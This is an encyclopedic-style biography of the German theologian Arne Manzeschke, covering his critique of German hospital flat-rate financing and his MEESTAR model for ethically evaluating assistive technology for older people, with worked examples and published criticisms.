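# Arne Manzeschke: German theologian and ethicist of care technology

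## From church leadership to the ethics of hospital economics

Arne Manzeschke, born in Hamburg in 1962, is a German Protestant theologian and pastor who became a professor of anthropology and ethics in Nuremberg. Anthropology here means the philosophical and theological study of what a human being is, not the study of cultures. He is best known as lead author of the study that produced MEESTAR, a procedure for judging the ethics of assistive technology for older people. He came to that subject indirectly, through the history of church leadership, the church's dealings with business thinking, and hospital finance.

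The main source for his early career is the CV he appended to *Diakonie und Ökonomie* (2009), a report on hospital payment. After two years of military service, he trained at Siemens in Munich from 1983 to 1985 as an engineering assistant in data technology. He then studied theology in Munich, Tübingen and Erlangen until 1992, and did a doctorate in church history from 1992 to 1995. An Erlangen foundation gave him a scholarship, but the CV does not list the university that awarded the degree.

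Future pastors in Germany study theology at a university and then serve a vicariate, a supervised apprenticeship in a parish, before ordination. Many later move between church and academic posts. Manzeschke served his vicariate from 1995 to 1997 in Forth, a parish in the Franconian market town of Eckental. IxTheo's *Manzeschke, Arne 1962-*, an entry in a theological library catalogue, lists "pastor" among his occupations, but the CV contains no ordination date and no parish post after the vicariate. It next lists him as managing director of a festival of the Nuremberg and Fürth churches (1997–99), director of studies at the preachers' seminary in Neuendettelsau (1999–2001), and a researcher in systematic theology at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (2001–04).

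In 2009 Manzeschke was using the title *Privatdozent*, which requires a habilitation, the German qualification after the doctorate that entitles a scholar to teach a subject independently at a university. He must therefore have completed his habilitation by then, but neither the CV nor his 2010 institute report, *Die Arbeitsstelle für Theologische Ethik und Anthropologie, Universität Bayreuth*, gives its date, the university or the subject of the thesis.

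### From the bishop's office to the market

*Persönlichkeit und Führung* (2000), "Personality and Leadership", is almost certainly Manzeschke's published doctoral thesis, because its catalogue record has the tag "Thesis" and its subject matches the doctorate in his CV. The 493-page book is about the Protestant bishop's office in Bavaria between the revolution of November 1918 and the Nazi seizure of power. Until 1918 the Bavarian king had been the formal head of the Protestant church in his territory. After the monarchy ended, the church had to decide for itself who should lead it and with what powers. *Die Verdrängung des bayerischen Kirchenpräsidenten Friedrich Veit und die Ermächtigung seines Nachfolgers* describes the end of this period, when Veit lost the presidency of the Bavarian church in spring 1933 and Hans Meiser took over as regional bishop.

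At Neuendettelsau, Manzeschke's work on the subject became practical. His publication list, Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg's *Publikationen* (2020), includes a 2002 article on the seminary's course programme, titled "Leading professionally as a pastoral challenge". Teaching pastors to lead professionally often involves management literature, and in the same year he reviewed several works on the church and business administration under the title "Faith as a credence good in the religious transaction". In economics, a credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot check even after using it. Medical treatment is a standard example, which makes his later move to hospitals seem less abrupt.

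He published further articles on Christians in a market society and on church and economy in 2002 and 2003. His work on the church culminated in *Die flexible Kirche* ("The Flexible Church", 2007), subtitled "Critical analyses of the economisation of the church". The Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg lists it among his monographs and does not mark it as a thesis. A year later he contributed a chapter to a volume attacking the German Protestant church's memorandum on entrepreneurship. The chapter's title separates "economy" from "economism". This distinction also matters for his hospital papers, where he accepts that money is scarce but objects to the reach of business reasoning.

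In 2004 he moved to the Institute for Medical Management and Health Sciences at the University of Bayreuth. Between 2004 and 2006 he published six pieces with the physician Eckhard Nagel, one of them with a third author. One appeared in the proceedings of a theology congress held in Zurich in September 2002, so the two may have known each other's work before the move. The joint papers combine his old subject with his new one. A 2006 article covers leadership in social organisations and the organisation of power. Another discusses whether high-technology medicine needs limits, and a 2004 contribution contrasts *Zuwenden* (turning towards a patient) with *Zuteilen* (allotting care to a patient).

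### What a flat rate rewards

On 1 January 2004 a new payment law became binding for German hospitals, with psychiatry exempt. Until then insurers had paid a daily rate. From then on they paid a flat rate per type of case, using diagnosis-related groups, or DRGs. As Manzeschke explains the mechanism, the hospital codes a patient's main diagnosis, adjusts it for secondary diagnoses and severity, and arrives at a relative weight. It then multiplies the weight by a base rate that hospitals and insurers negotiate each year:

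payment = relative weight × base rate

If the base rate were 3,000 euros, a case weighted 1.5 would earn the hospital 4,500 euros. Within limits, a longer stay adds costs but no income. The hospital therefore gains from short stays, few empty beds and no tests beyond the diagnosis, as the legislators intended. It also gains from patients who cost less than their group's average and loses on those who cost more. Noll and Wolf, two economists at Pforzheim, conclude in *Hält die Krankenhaus-Regulierung ethischen Kriterien stand?* (2017) that German hospital financing aims more at economic efficiency than at a stronger focus on patients, and that the dominance of costs leads to conflicts.

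For Manzeschke, the model comes from the factory, where a standardised product is quicker and cheaper to make. He calls the result the industrialisation of everyday clinical life. It is part of a larger process of *economisation*, which he defined in 2010 as turning services into commodities and running their structures and processes by business methods. He considers the problem most acute in hospitals of the Diakonie, the organised social and health services of Germany's Protestant churches. Besides care that meets professional standards, their staff owe patients a kind of attention and company that the churches derive from a Christian view of the human being and that the flat rate does not cover.

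### Eighty interviews

His Bayreuth project examined how the new system affected the people working under it. A physician had initiated the study, two foundations and a Diakonie provider in Hanover paid for it, and Manzeschke carried it out with a doctoral student from nursing science. They held hour-long interviews with 80 people in seven hospitals, four of them denominational, two municipal and one private. Nineteen of the interviewees worked in medicine, 22 in nursing, 23 in administration and management, and 16 in chaplaincy and social work. The researchers left patients out, reasoning that patients could not compare treatment before and after the change, and asked staff what they would want if they were patients in their own hospital. They then presented theses from the interviews to four focus groups, one for each professional field, with 14 participants.

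Almost all the staff wanted more time with patients and said that documentation was taking it up. Many doctors and nurses found it hard to reconcile their wish to attend to sick people and help them with the demands of the working day. Manzeschke reads this as a loss of professional standing as well as of morale. He fears that DRGs replace a profession's own standard of good work with a measure of each person's contribution to revenue. He concedes that the distress might be generational, and that later staff, having known only revenue-optimised work, may be comfortable thinking of patients as customers. That would hardly reassure him, because the cause of the distress would remain. He quotes the philosopher Karel Kosik's view that *homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic models, is a fiction as a description of humanity in general but real within the system that requires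 such behaviour.

The findings on patients are more mixed. Some gained autonomy and a greater say in their treatment, but those whose cases were unlucrative or who could not pay seemed to be at risk of being avoided or passed on. Hospitals discharged patients sooner, often with too little explanation and a poorly organised handover to whoever looked after them next. They were also acquiring more technical and administrative equipment, which put distance between carers and patients that Manzeschke calls a form of alienation.

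He goes on to argue that care is more than a service for sale. Hospitals can organise care, but nobody can produce health, and patients and carers bring cultural, religious and moral expectations that cannot be reduced to ordered preferences. Trust and conversation take time, and people recover at their own pace, but the flat rate rewards hospitals for shortening both. If a hospital chooses and treats patients for the revenue they bring, the patient becomes a factor of production. Manzeschke borrows the formula from Kühn and Simon, who warned in 2001 that treating the sick could become the means and revenue the end. He says only that such a reversal "announces itself".

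The argument about ends and means is the stronger half of the paper and does not depend on the interviews. For the empirical half, Manzeschke acknowledges that no study design allowed a clean comparison of before and after, because too much was changing at once: shorter stays, the closure of surplus beds, a European ruling on doctors' on-call hours, and new ideas about patient autonomy. He calls the DRGs carriers of the symptoms of a much older process. On the next page he nevertheless writes that DRGs "change" how staff see their work, their patients and themselves.

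The timing of the study adds to this problem. According to BMG (2009), a review from the Federal Ministry of Health, the DRG system was budget-neutral in 2003 and 2004, and its economic effects began only in 2005, when hospitals' individual base rates started to converge on a common price in each state. Manzeschke presented his results in Oxford in August 2006, so his interviewees had experienced at most about a year and a half of real redistribution. Klinke (2007), in *Auswirkungen des DRG-Entgeltsystems auf Arbeitsbedingungen*, used a far broader base, a representative survey of German hospital doctors, and also reported conflicts between business requirements and patient care. But that survey dates from 2004, before any budgets had shifted, so it is better evidence for the older process than for an effect of the DRGs.

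Members of the project's advisory board had the word "economisation" removed from the title of the funding application because they found it too polemical, but it was later used in the title of the closing symposium.

### The case for the other side

A daily rate rewards hospitals for keeping patients longer, which wastes insurance money that could treat others. The flat rate per case was meant to end this and make costs comparable, and the law also required quality management so that hospitals would not save money at the expense of care. *Ethik und Fallpauschalen* (2005), a medical journal article from the system's first years, weighed the hope of lower costs against a doubt about patients with several illnesses, when the effects on both were still unknown.

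One objection is that Manzeschke blames economic thinking for a problem that politics created. The Ärztekammer Nordrhein, a regional medical association, has reported the argument that economic rationality does not really dominate hospitals, because they pay market prices for wages, drugs and energy while the state regulates what they may charge. Politics has therefore suspended the ordinary link between cost and price. Manzeschke's report already makes much of this argument. It describes hospitals as caught between market incentives and a planned economy of budgets and set prices, a contradiction no single hospital can resolve. But the objection implies that better prices would solve the problem, whereas on Manzeschke's account they would ease the pressure and the patient would still be a source of revenue.

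In a 2009 article on hospital privatisation, Manzeschke asked whether private hospitals do the same work at the same quality for less money, as their defenders promise. He had already written on private equity in the sector, and in 2010 he co-edited a volume on privatisation with Friedrich Heubel and Matthias Kettner. idw's *Privatisierte Krankenhäuser im Spannungsfeld zwischen Ethik und Ökonomie*, the press release for the volume, states its basic norm that helpers may not exploit patients' dependence on them for financial or other interests of their own. Patients depend on helpers because they are in need, and someone with a broken hip mostly cannot walk away as a customer can. The norm applies equally to municipal and church hospitals. The Bayreuth study, with one private hospital among seven, could not show that ownership makes the difference, and Manzeschke reports that those involved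 generally thought tight external conditions made all hospitals behave more or less alike.

He continued to write about DRGs until at least 2012, including twice in Swiss publications while Switzerland was preparing its own version. In 2012, Rüegger and colleagues published a reply to him in the journal *Ethik in der Medizin*, and he responded with *Zur Sache*. It is unclear from the titles which of his articles was in dispute, so the exchange cannot be taken as a rebuttal of his hospital critique.

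The medical ethicist Georg Marckmann offered a friendlier challenge in lecture slides (2012), arguing that ethics stays ineffective as long as it opposes economics, because hospitals run by other rules and one person's conscience cannot make up for a failing organisation. In the same slides, he used Paracelsus's line that only the dose makes the poison, taken from a 2011 article by Manzeschke, which suggests that their views were fairly close. In his later article *Ökonomisierung im Gesundheitswesen als organisationsethische Herausforderung* (2021), Marckmann cites Manzeschke among the critics of economisation, traces the cost pressure mainly to political decisions, and looks for answers in organisational ethics.

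Manzeschke's thinking had been moving in the same direction. In a journal editorial, Heubel, Kettner and Manzeschke (2012) observed that it is easy to say "one" ought to correct the hospitals' problems, and asked who "one" might be. They turned to the organisation, whose purpose has to fit the purposes of the people acting in it. Policy has since moved a little in that direction too. *Die Krankenhausreform in Deutschland*, a social-ethical commentary, describes a reform that combines case rates with payments for keeping capacity ready, so that a ward receives some funding even when its beds are empty.

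## The Bayreuth research unit and the turn to assistive technology

In summer 2007 the University of Bayreuth opened a small unit for theological ethics and anthropology, the Arbeitsstelle für Theologische Ethik und Anthropologie, in its faculty of cultural studies, with Manzeschke as its head. By 2010 he held the rank of *Akademischer Oberrat*, a senior civil-service post below professor. The unit studied the overlap of economics, health, technology and religion, and while there he began to write about sensors and robots in the care of older people.

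### A theologian among economists

Theologians at German universities usually work in theology faculties or train teachers of religious education. Bayreuth had cut its chairs for training these teachers in a structural reform. It then created a theology post whose holder taught students of health economics, philosophy and economics, religious studies, and general economics. In his 2010 report on the unit, Manzeschke called this an innovation and a gamble. He wrote that interdisciplinary work took more effort than work within one discipline and was often more exciting, but that the university politics were simply more tiring. Everyone welcomes such work, he wrote, but nobody is responsible for it ("Alle begrüßen solche Arbeit, niemand ist zuständig").

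He divided the unit's work into four areas, two of them teaching. Students of cultural studies who specialised in religion learned the basics of theology and its methods. More of the teaching dealt with ethical questions in religion, business and health, and students from all the programmes could attend. The other two areas were non-profit organisations under pressure to behave like businesses, and technical assistance in old age.

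Manzeschke did the non-profit work with Alexander Brink, Bayreuth's professor of business ethics. They had known each other since at least January 2006, when they spoke together to the pastors of the Erlangen deanery about God, money and the church, according to Manzeschke's list of lectures, *Vorträge und Veranstaltungen* (2021). In March 2010 they gave a joint talk in Göttingen on promises in non-profit organisations. The paper they published that year added contracts and supererogation, the philosophers' word for good acts that go beyond duty. A nurse who stays with a dying patient after her shift does something that no contract requires and no flat rate pays for, and her employer may come to count on it. A joint paper from 2014 uses unjustified extra demands in non-profit organisations as its example. By 2020 the two were writing about digitalisation in car-making, finance and health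 care.

As a theologian teaching economists, Manzeschke had to decide how much theology to assume. He argued that theology should make its own contribution, but in terms that let people who do not share its premises at least follow the reasoning and see why it matters for a public decision. He cites a 2001 speech on faith and knowledge in which the philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked secular citizens to stay open to what religious language can express, and believers to translate their convictions for everyone else. For example, a pastor might believe that a woman with severe dementia keeps her dignity because God knows her by name. In a debate about monitoring her flat, he would have to point to something a nurse of any belief or none could recognise, such as the difference between looking after her and collecting data on her.

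The more successful such a translation is, the harder it is to tell what theology has added. Manzeschke's 2011 essay on robots in care doesn't appeal to God or scripture, and the only theological work it cites is a volume on the body. Even its guiding idea, that some decisions also settle what kind of human being one is, comes from the philosopher Gernot Böhme. The 2010 report offers a partial reply, stating that there are good theological reasons to leave open questions such as what distinguishes a human being from an animal, a robot or God, but without giving them.

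### Who answers for a missed fall?

German ministries and industry used the name ambient assisted living (AAL) for sensors, alarms, telecare and robots meant to help older people live independently at home. AAL had its own national congress from 2008. The research ministry (BMBF) and the electrical engineering association VDE wanted the January 2009 congress to concentrate on realistic use cases and so encourage products that met a need and suited the market, according to VDE's programme, *2. Deutscher AAL-Kongress*. Manzeschke spoke there on the ethical problems of AAL, and his contribution fills five pages of the proceedings.

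He returned a year later with a paper on responsibility, written with the physician Frank Oehmichen. Their longer article on the subject, *‚Tilgung des Zufälligen‘* ("erasing the accidental"), appeared in 2010. In the same year Manzeschke published a paper of his own, "A new irresponsibility?" Oehmichen's interest in how machines affect patients extended beyond AAL. According to Evangelische Hochschule Nürnberg, the two also wrote in 2011 about people who are "chronically critically ill", a condition they describe as a consequence of intensive care.

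In the 2011 essay, based on a talk in Aachen that February, Manzeschke asks whether technical assistance and robotics dehumanise health care. He begins with their advantages. Devices are reputed to be cheaper than staff, and they need no holidays. They can spare people some of the shame of needing help, and they are available when no carer is. But once nurses, doctors, social workers and relatives share the work with machines that monitor and sometimes steer, it becomes hard, morally and legally, to trace a decision to one person. Manzeschke insists that somebody must still answer for it. He argues that the rules should take account of the technology's partial autonomy but leave the final decision, and responsibility for it, with a human being.

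He mentions sensors that call for help after a fall. An invented case shows how such a system can fail. A woman of 84 lives alone with motion sensors in her flat. If software classifies a movement as a fall, it alerts a call centre, where an operator phones her and sends a nurse if she doesn't answer. One night she slides slowly off her bed. The software classifies this as sitting down and doesn't send an alert, so she lies on the floor until morning.

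Nobody decided to leave the woman on the floor, and everyone involved acted reasonably. The manufacturer can show that the system met its specification. The service company had made the software less sensitive because nurses complained that every false alarm took them away from someone else. Her daughter used to ring every evening but stopped when the sensors were installed.

Now suppose the alarm does go off, but the operator, after four false alarms from the same flat that week, waits twenty minutes. This time the operator can be blamed, though the employer who decided how many flats one operator should watch surely shares the blame.

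Manzeschke's demand for a human final decision works for the ignored alarm, since the operator had a decision to make. It helps much less with the missed one, because the software never passed the event on and no one had anything to decide that night. Responsibility would have to lie further back, with whoever set the sensitivity and whoever should have asked the daughter if she would go on ringing. Manzeschke's habit of writing about "arrangements" of people and technology, and not only about devices, suggests a similar view, but he does not reach it in 2011. He says that it is partly unclear how to conceive of such responsibility or put it into practice, and he cites his article with Oehmichen, in which he notes that the first applications had brought neither legal nor moral clarity.

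Patients rang bells that nobody answered long before there was software, and the law already has rules for defective products and negligence. Those rules may well settle who pays, but they are less help with the daughter, who broke no rule and whose evening call was probably the better alarm. Manzeschke considers liability less urgent than how people's sense of what they owe one another changes when a system takes over part of the watching. He also stresses that the people at the centre of these arrangements are often the least able to check the technology or to decide for themselves.

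He had no evidence that relatives withdraw in this way, and he did not claim any. He presented the essay as a sketch for future research and called for close observation of the systems already in use, alongside more basic work in ethics and the philosophy of technology.

### When people have to fit the system

The other warning, in the 2010 report, is that assistive devices could grow into *Herrschaftssysteme*, systems of domination, that make questionable demands on people to adapt. Manzeschke writes that ethical, social and legal questions need attention to prevent this. Even a motion sensor can create pressure to adapt. The woman in the flat will soon learn that a long bath sets off a call, and that reaching the phone quickly saves trouble. After a few months she may, without being told to, be arranging her day so that the software registers it as normal. The 2011 essay asks how constant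 monitoring, based on statistics and geared to risk, affects the way people see themselves, and whether it overlooks the particular body being monitored.

The essay also describes how an offer of help can become a requirement. Makers and funders of AAL promise to strengthen older people's autonomy, a goal Manzeschke supports. But he worries that people who need or want another person to look after them will be given a device instead, on the grounds that they can now manage alone. He calls the result pseudo-autonomy, in which a wish for company is met with technology or not at all. In the most extreme cases, machines replace human contact, and he gives the robotic seal Paro as an example.

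But all aids require some adaptation. A walking frame changes how a person moves through a room, and a nursing home sets its residents' mealtimes. A flat full of sensors may leave the woman much freer than a nursing home would. Much therefore depends on what counts as "questionable", and Manzeschke gives no test for this in either text. One possible test is whether she could switch the system off and still get help. If she could not, "domination" would sound less exaggerated.

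He declines to give a yes or no answer on whether the technology dehumanises care. He wants to use the question to find problems, and he adds that any such effect comes partly from the machines but especially from what people wrongly expect of them. Near the end he asks whether we want to keep the difference between human and machine at all, and why. That is a surprisingly open question for a theologian, though it fits his view that such questions should stay open. He says less about enhancement, observing only that aids can go beyond replacing a lost ability, and that in old age this might put off dying, as medicine already does.

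### Did hospital finance lead him here?

In the 2010 report, Manzeschke explains his interest in assistive technology by the ageing population, the shortage of nurses and doctors, and a change in what people expect, from protective care towards help that preserves their independence. He presents his critique of economisation as a separate area of work in the same report, and does not describe assistive technology as bringing the logic of flat-rate medicine into people's homes.

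His publications and lectures suggest a connection between his criticism of hospital economics and his work on assistive technology. In November 2007 he spoke in Göttingen to a working group on hospital privatisation at the Academy for Ethics in Medicine, the German society for medical ethics. Three years later to the day, he spoke there again at a session of the academy's newly founded group on the ethics of AAL. In 2010 his two-page piece on whether robots will replace people appeared in a magazine annual on humanity and economy in care, which he edited with Andreas Heller. The language carries over too. That same year he published an essay on the Diakonie titled "Domination – servitude". His earlier criticism of hospital economics is also plainly present in the 2011 essay, where he cites an industry forecast that the AAL market in Europe and the United States would grow from 3 billion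 dollars in 2010 to 7.7 billion in 2012, and wonders how a growing market is supposed to save money.

But other work could also have led him to the subject. He lectured on the limits of high-technology medicine in Dresden in September 2005, while he was still working on hospital payment, and the series that printed that paper also printed "A new irresponsibility?" five years later. He wrote about living with transplanted organs in 2007 and 2008, and spoke at two hearings on nanomedicine in early 2008. These pieces are about how technology affects people's bodies and their sense of who they are, a concern at least as strong in the AAL papers as money. His training in data technology at Siemens would be an equally neat explanation, and the 2010 report does not mention that either.

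Manzeschke kept speaking about money and hospitals as he took up assistive technology. Judging by the titles on his lecture list, one of his 20 appearances in 2009 concerned assistive or networked technology, and most of the rest were about money, hospitals or both. Four of 15 appearances concerned such technology in 2010, and nine of 25 in 2011. During this period, his unit helped to organise a conference in Hanover on technical assistance in nursing and medicine, paid for by a church foundation. Universität Bayreuth announced afterwards that an application would follow in 2011 for funding to research how much technology the care of human beings can bear. The federal study that produced MEESTAR came soon after, though it is unclear whether it grew out of that application.

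Hospital economics gave Manzeschke some of his questions and audiences, but it is probably too strong to say that it led to his work on assistive technology. The 2010 report contains one hint that he saw the two subjects as closer than its layout suggests. Manzeschke lists nuclear energy, medical technology, surveillance and techniques of administration among the human inventions that have become a danger to their inventors. A system for coding patients and pricing their cases seems to be one such administrative technique.

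## The federal study and the MEESTAR model

In 2012 the research ministry, the BMBF, wanted to know what ethical problems its assistive-technology projects raised. VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, which handled accompanying research on AAL for the ministry, commissioned a study from a team led by Manzeschke, who by then worked at the Institute Technology-Theology-Natural Sciences (TTN) at LMU Munich. The team began in January and delivered its results in October. Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues published a summary in January 2013 as *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme* ("Ethical questions in the field of age-appropriate assistive systems"). An English edition, *Model for the Ethical Evaluation of Socio-technical Arrangements*, appeared in 2015.

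The ministry also ordered companion studies on economics, law and users. In his essay *Angewandte Ethik organisieren* (2015), Manzeschke writes that the ethics study was meant to help projects deal with ethical questions early, and so raise acceptance among users and lower barriers to the market. The team looked at projects the ministry was already funding, reviewed the theoretical literature, interviewed experts and held focus groups. Manzeschke later called the empirical part small.

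His co-authors were Karsten Weber, a philosopher at the technical university in Cottbus; Elisabeth Rother of the TTN; and Heiner Fangerau of the University of Ulm's institute for the history, theory and ethics of medicine.

The brochure lists Manzeschke as sole project leader and first of its four authors, but it does not attribute chapters to individual authors, so it is hard to tell who contributed what. Some passages are recognisably his. The brochure cites his 2011 essay on robots in care for the demand that somebody remain identifiable as responsible, and for the claim that devices replace human company mainly because people expect the wrong things of them.

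Much of the model came from outside the team. Grüber and Loevskaya (2020) report in *Instrumente für die ethische Reflexion über Technik im Alter*, a review of seven such tools, that the ministry prescribed three of the model's seven ethical dimensions (participation, care and safety) and the team identified the other four. The team adapted the four-stage scale from a 2009 scheme for judging gene and cell therapy, and took the three levels from the ethics of technology and business, where they were already common. The team can claim credit for combining these parts and for the idea of working through the model in a group.

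### Fifteen guidelines

The first result was a set of 15 guidelines, mainly for developers and sellers of assistive systems. Under these, systems should support self-determination and social participation, stay safe even when something fails, be easy to use and be open to everyone. The guidelines also cover privacy, data protection, informed consent, liability, contracts, training and the provider's duty to act for the user's benefit. One requires a separate check before anyone uses a system with a person who has cognitive impairments. The remaining two concern how technology portrays old age and how it pressures people to conform.

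Several of the guidelines address worries Manzeschke had raised in 2010 and 2011. Users should be able to switch a system off, temporarily or permanently, and the provider has to make clear who is responsible when they do. The liability guideline includes a warning against a vacuum of responsibility. Under another guideline, developers should disclose it when people start to arrange their days around technical routines or measured values, and should prevent this if users find it intrusive.

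Other guidelines are more aspirational. One is that access should not depend on income, but Manzeschke and colleagues report that nobody had settled who would pay for the systems, and that buyers would probably have to cover the cost themselves at first. There was still no proof that the technology saved money.

### How MEESTAR works

MEESTAR, the second result, is short for *Modell zur ethischen Evaluation sozio-technischer Arrangements*. A group uses the model to examine, along three axes, the whole arrangement of a particular person who needs help, the people around that person and the proposed devices. The first axis consists of the seven dimensions, each with its own questions.

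| Dimension | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Care | When does well-meant care become patronising? When does technical support change people's relation to themselves in ways they do not want? |
| Self-determination | How can others support it in people who no longer meet the usual criteria for deciding for themselves? What if it conflicts with their claim to care? |
| Safety | Do people lose abilities because they rely on the device? What if they feel safer but are not? |
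| Justice | Who gets access, and who pays how much? What do the generations owe each other? |
| Privacy | How can a design protect privacy beyond the control of data, especially for people with cognitive impairments? |
| Participation | What kind of social life do older people want, and which kinds does the system promote or hinder? |
| Self-conception | What pressure comes from medical and technical images of old age? Does the device set a standard of normal behaviour? |

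The second axis shows how serious a problem is. Manzeschke illustrates its four stages in *Ethische Herausforderungen technologischen Wandels* (2015), a lecture on the study. At stage I the use is harmless, as when a device takes over a task that never troubled anyone. Stage II problems can be managed in practice, for instance with better information, an off switch or data protection. Stage III problems are so sensitive that the project must either monitor them permanently or hold back until it understands the risk better. At stage IV the group should reject the use. Participants in the study's focus groups always used stages II to IV as well, and the team concluded that a rating of stage I alone was unlikely in real life.

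The third axis covers the individual, organisational and social levels. The social level matters because a device can suit its user and still have unwelcome effects elsewhere. In the lecture, Manzeschke gives the example of a planned reform of care insurance, under which people would count as independent if they could manage a task with an aid but without another person. More devices could then keep a person's official need for care low and save the insurers money, which would give technical help priority over human help. This argument resembles his earlier criticism of hospital finance.

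The scale has one neutral value and three negative ones. The team wanted to ensure, as a minimum, that systems do little or no harm, so it did not let benefits offset problems. Yet it also held that some harm is acceptable if those affected agree and the benefit outweighs it. The scale does not allow for weighing harm against benefit, so this has to happen elsewhere.

MEESTAR's seven dimensions and three levels give 21 possible places for a problem, but the team ruled out a quantitative result and thought a single clear verdict would be rare. It also wanted groups to repeat the exercise, because a helpful arrangement can become harmful. Someone who relies on a device to spare her effort may, over the years, lose the abilities she needs to live alone. On the organisational level, a service that promises instant help may need a large pool of volunteers. People with time to volunteer are often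 out of work, so the care of vulnerable people could fall to others who are vulnerable themselves.

From October 2012 the BMBF recommended two-day MEESTAR workshops to projects in one of its funding lines and paid extra for them. Manzeschke says the ethicist's expertise lies mainly in structuring the problems, while the participants supply the moral intuitions and the experience. Grüber and Loevskaya quote an unusually exact account of one workshop, held at the Technical University of Berlin:

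1. The organisers present the model and a scenario of use.
2. The participants form three mixed groups, one for each level.
3. Each group goes through the seven dimensions and notes problems on cards.
4. It sorts the problems into the four stages.
5. The groups present their results to one another.
6. Everyone combines the problems into clusters for the project to work on.

### Tracking a man with dementia

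Manzeschke mentions GPS locators for people who lose their way as a case that weighing goods or norms does not clearly settle. Suppose a 79-year-old man with dementia walks to the river every morning. He has got lost twice, and his daughter wants him to wear a watch that shows her where he is.

On the individual level, the watch improves his safety because his daughter could find him within minutes. It reduces his privacy because she would also know whom he visits and where he sits. It could support his self-determination, since his family may not let him go out alone without it, but it also limits it by letting her track him. Under care, the group would ask whether she will start ringing him whenever he leaves his usual route. On the organisational level, someone has to check the map while she is at work and have a person to send to him. On the social level, a family that refuses such a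 watch may one day seem negligent.

A group might put the privacy problem at stage III and then look for ways to reduce it. The watch could transmit his position only after he has been out for two hours, and he could have agreed to this while he still understood what the watch did. That might lower the privacy problem to stage II. But in January he could be out in the cold for two hours before the watch showed where he was, so the change that protects his privacy makes him less safe. MEESTAR helps the group see this conflict, but the group has to decide how long the delay should be. If the family sewed a tracker into his coat against his will, the group would find it hard to avoid a stage IV rating.

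### MEESTAR in use

Manzeschke used the model in many projects himself. His list of lectures records a two-day MEESTAR workshop in Bielefeld in January 2015 with KogniHome, a BMBF project, and another with the same project two years later, which fits the advice to repeat the exercise. In July 2016 he trained others in Bielefeld to work with the model, and that November he held a workshop in Tübingen with KRISTINA, an EU project developing a computer agent with social skills. The list doesn't include results from any of these workshops.

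Researchers outside the original team have also used MEESTAR. Wutzkowsky and Böckmann, from the computer science department of a university in Dortmund, reported their results in *Using MEESTAR to Identify Ethical and Social Issues* (2018). Their project, PIQ, was building a platform and an app for people in need of care in four neighbourhoods of Gelsenkirchen. They chose MEESTAR over two alternatives because it offered a clear method, but they changed the procedure. They began with interviews and visits to home care, derived scenarios from them, narrowed the model's broad questions, and compared risks with benefits. Specialists in ethics, medical informatics and social science then checked the findings in a workshop.

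They examined eight conflicts. They placed a tracking function, much like the daughter's watch, at stage II. Users can switch it off and limit who may see their location and when, and anyone who looks it up has to give a reason, which the system records. These safeguards are sensible, but an off switch and a log are of little use to someone who has forgotten that the function exists. A marketplace for help among neighbours was placed at stage III because strangers could abuse it, and an organisation was to supervise it. The developers also considered a warning about dangerous combinations of drugs. They placed it at stage IV because they feared that users might stop taking a medicine without asking a doctor, and they left it out until they had a safe solution.

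Two of the eight conflicts, both under self-conception, received no stage. They were whether users would become dependent on the system and whether it would change their behaviour. Manzeschke considers these questions central, but the project, then at its midpoint, postponed them.

The second case is a robotic shower for people who cannot wash themselves. *A robotic shower system* (Klein and Schlömer, 2017) reports on four focus groups with 14 older people and nine professional carers. In the first three groups, each participant had three adhesive dots to mark the most important dimensions. Both the older people and the carers valued autonomy, which received nine dots from 11 older people and eight from nine carers. They differed sharply on self-conception, which received seven dots from the older people and none from the carers, as well as on safety (three and eight) and justice (one and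 six).

The older participants judged the shower to be at stage II in every dimension, and some preferred a machine to a human helper for such an intimate task. The carers pointed out that a machine would not talk with people while washing them, encourage them to do small things unaided, or notice skin changes before they become pressure sores. For some clients, the carer is the only person they speak to all day.

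### Objections and replies

Grüber and Loevskaya find the descriptions of the dimensions demanding, especially that of self-conception, and say the published reports do not show how participants connect the dimensions with their own work. Klein and Schlömer had the same trouble in practice. They explained the terms in simple language but had the impression that the meanings blurred as the session went on, and three hours tired some participants, especially those from a nursing home. Manzeschke replies that the model starts from what participants already find troubling rather than deriving judgements from principles, and that the dimensions only give their discussion a structure. This is a good answer to a philosophical objection, but it does little to help tired nursing-home residents follow the discussion.

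Klein and Schlömer also cite an argument from a review of the ethics of care robots that principle-based approaches lead people to assess the machines when they should be reflecting openly on how the robots are used. They think this criticism could apply to MEESTAR. They report that Weber refuses to assign MEESTAR to any one theory and recommends using it as a form of discourse ethics, in which the quality of the discussion matters most.

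If so, the results depend heavily on who takes part. Klein and Schlömer concede that their results reflect the participants' subjective judgements, and their dots show this: a group of carers alone would have given self-conception no weight. The Berlin workshop had 13 participants: two project leaders, five researchers, three students and three people with an interest in the project. According to the 2013 brochure, judgements depend on perspective, a group must disclose this and include different perspectives, and no result is valid for all time. But nothing in the model prevents a project from inviting only its own staff.

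The lack of a rule for conflicts is deliberate. Wutzkowsky and Böckmann note that MEESTAR offers no definitive assessment of a system, and Manzeschke would agree. He rejects a checklist with points because it would soothe developers' consciences or let them hand over their responsibility. The team held that people must negotiate such trade-offs afresh each time. This is reasonable, but when a group cannot agree, the decision presumably falls to whoever runs the project. Grüber and Loevskaya observe that most projects use the model more to raise participants' awareness of ethical questions than to decide whether to use a technology. They suspect that one project, on safe movement for people with dementia, used it as a kind of checklist.

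Weber has since developed a successor, MEESTAR2, which he presents in *Extended Model for Ethical Evaluation* (2018) as suitable for technologies beyond assisted living. Klein and Schlömer add that he stresses that the dimensions can differ in importance or conflict. Neither point departs much from the original model. The 2013 brochure already warned of conflicts, and by 2015 projects had applied the original to telemedicine and to devices that support workers' strength in factories. The original also stayed in use. In *Ethische Annäherungen an die Corona-Warn-App* (2022), D'Angelo, Haltaufderheide and colleagues took it as their starting point for examining Germany's contact-tracing app.

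Weber and Manzeschke differ more in how they justify the work. Weber opens by warning that developers who neglect ethical, legal and social questions risk a product that users reject and that fails economically. Manzeschke is uneasy about this argument. In a footnote to his 2015 essay, he admits that ethics commissioned in this way can easily look like a fig leaf that only procures acceptance. He defends the work by arguing that an ethics concerned only with its own purity would have almost no effect. He compares the ethicist's position to the problem of dirty hands in political philosophy, where someone has to do a questionable thing to achieve a good one.

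The suspicion is hard to dismiss, since the ministry wanted acceptance, paid for the workshops and funded the projects under review. Grüber and Loevskaya found that authors who had worked with MEESTAR rated it positively, but most were reporting on their own projects. The drug warning that the Gelsenkirchen developers had considered and left out is better evidence for Manzeschke's defence.

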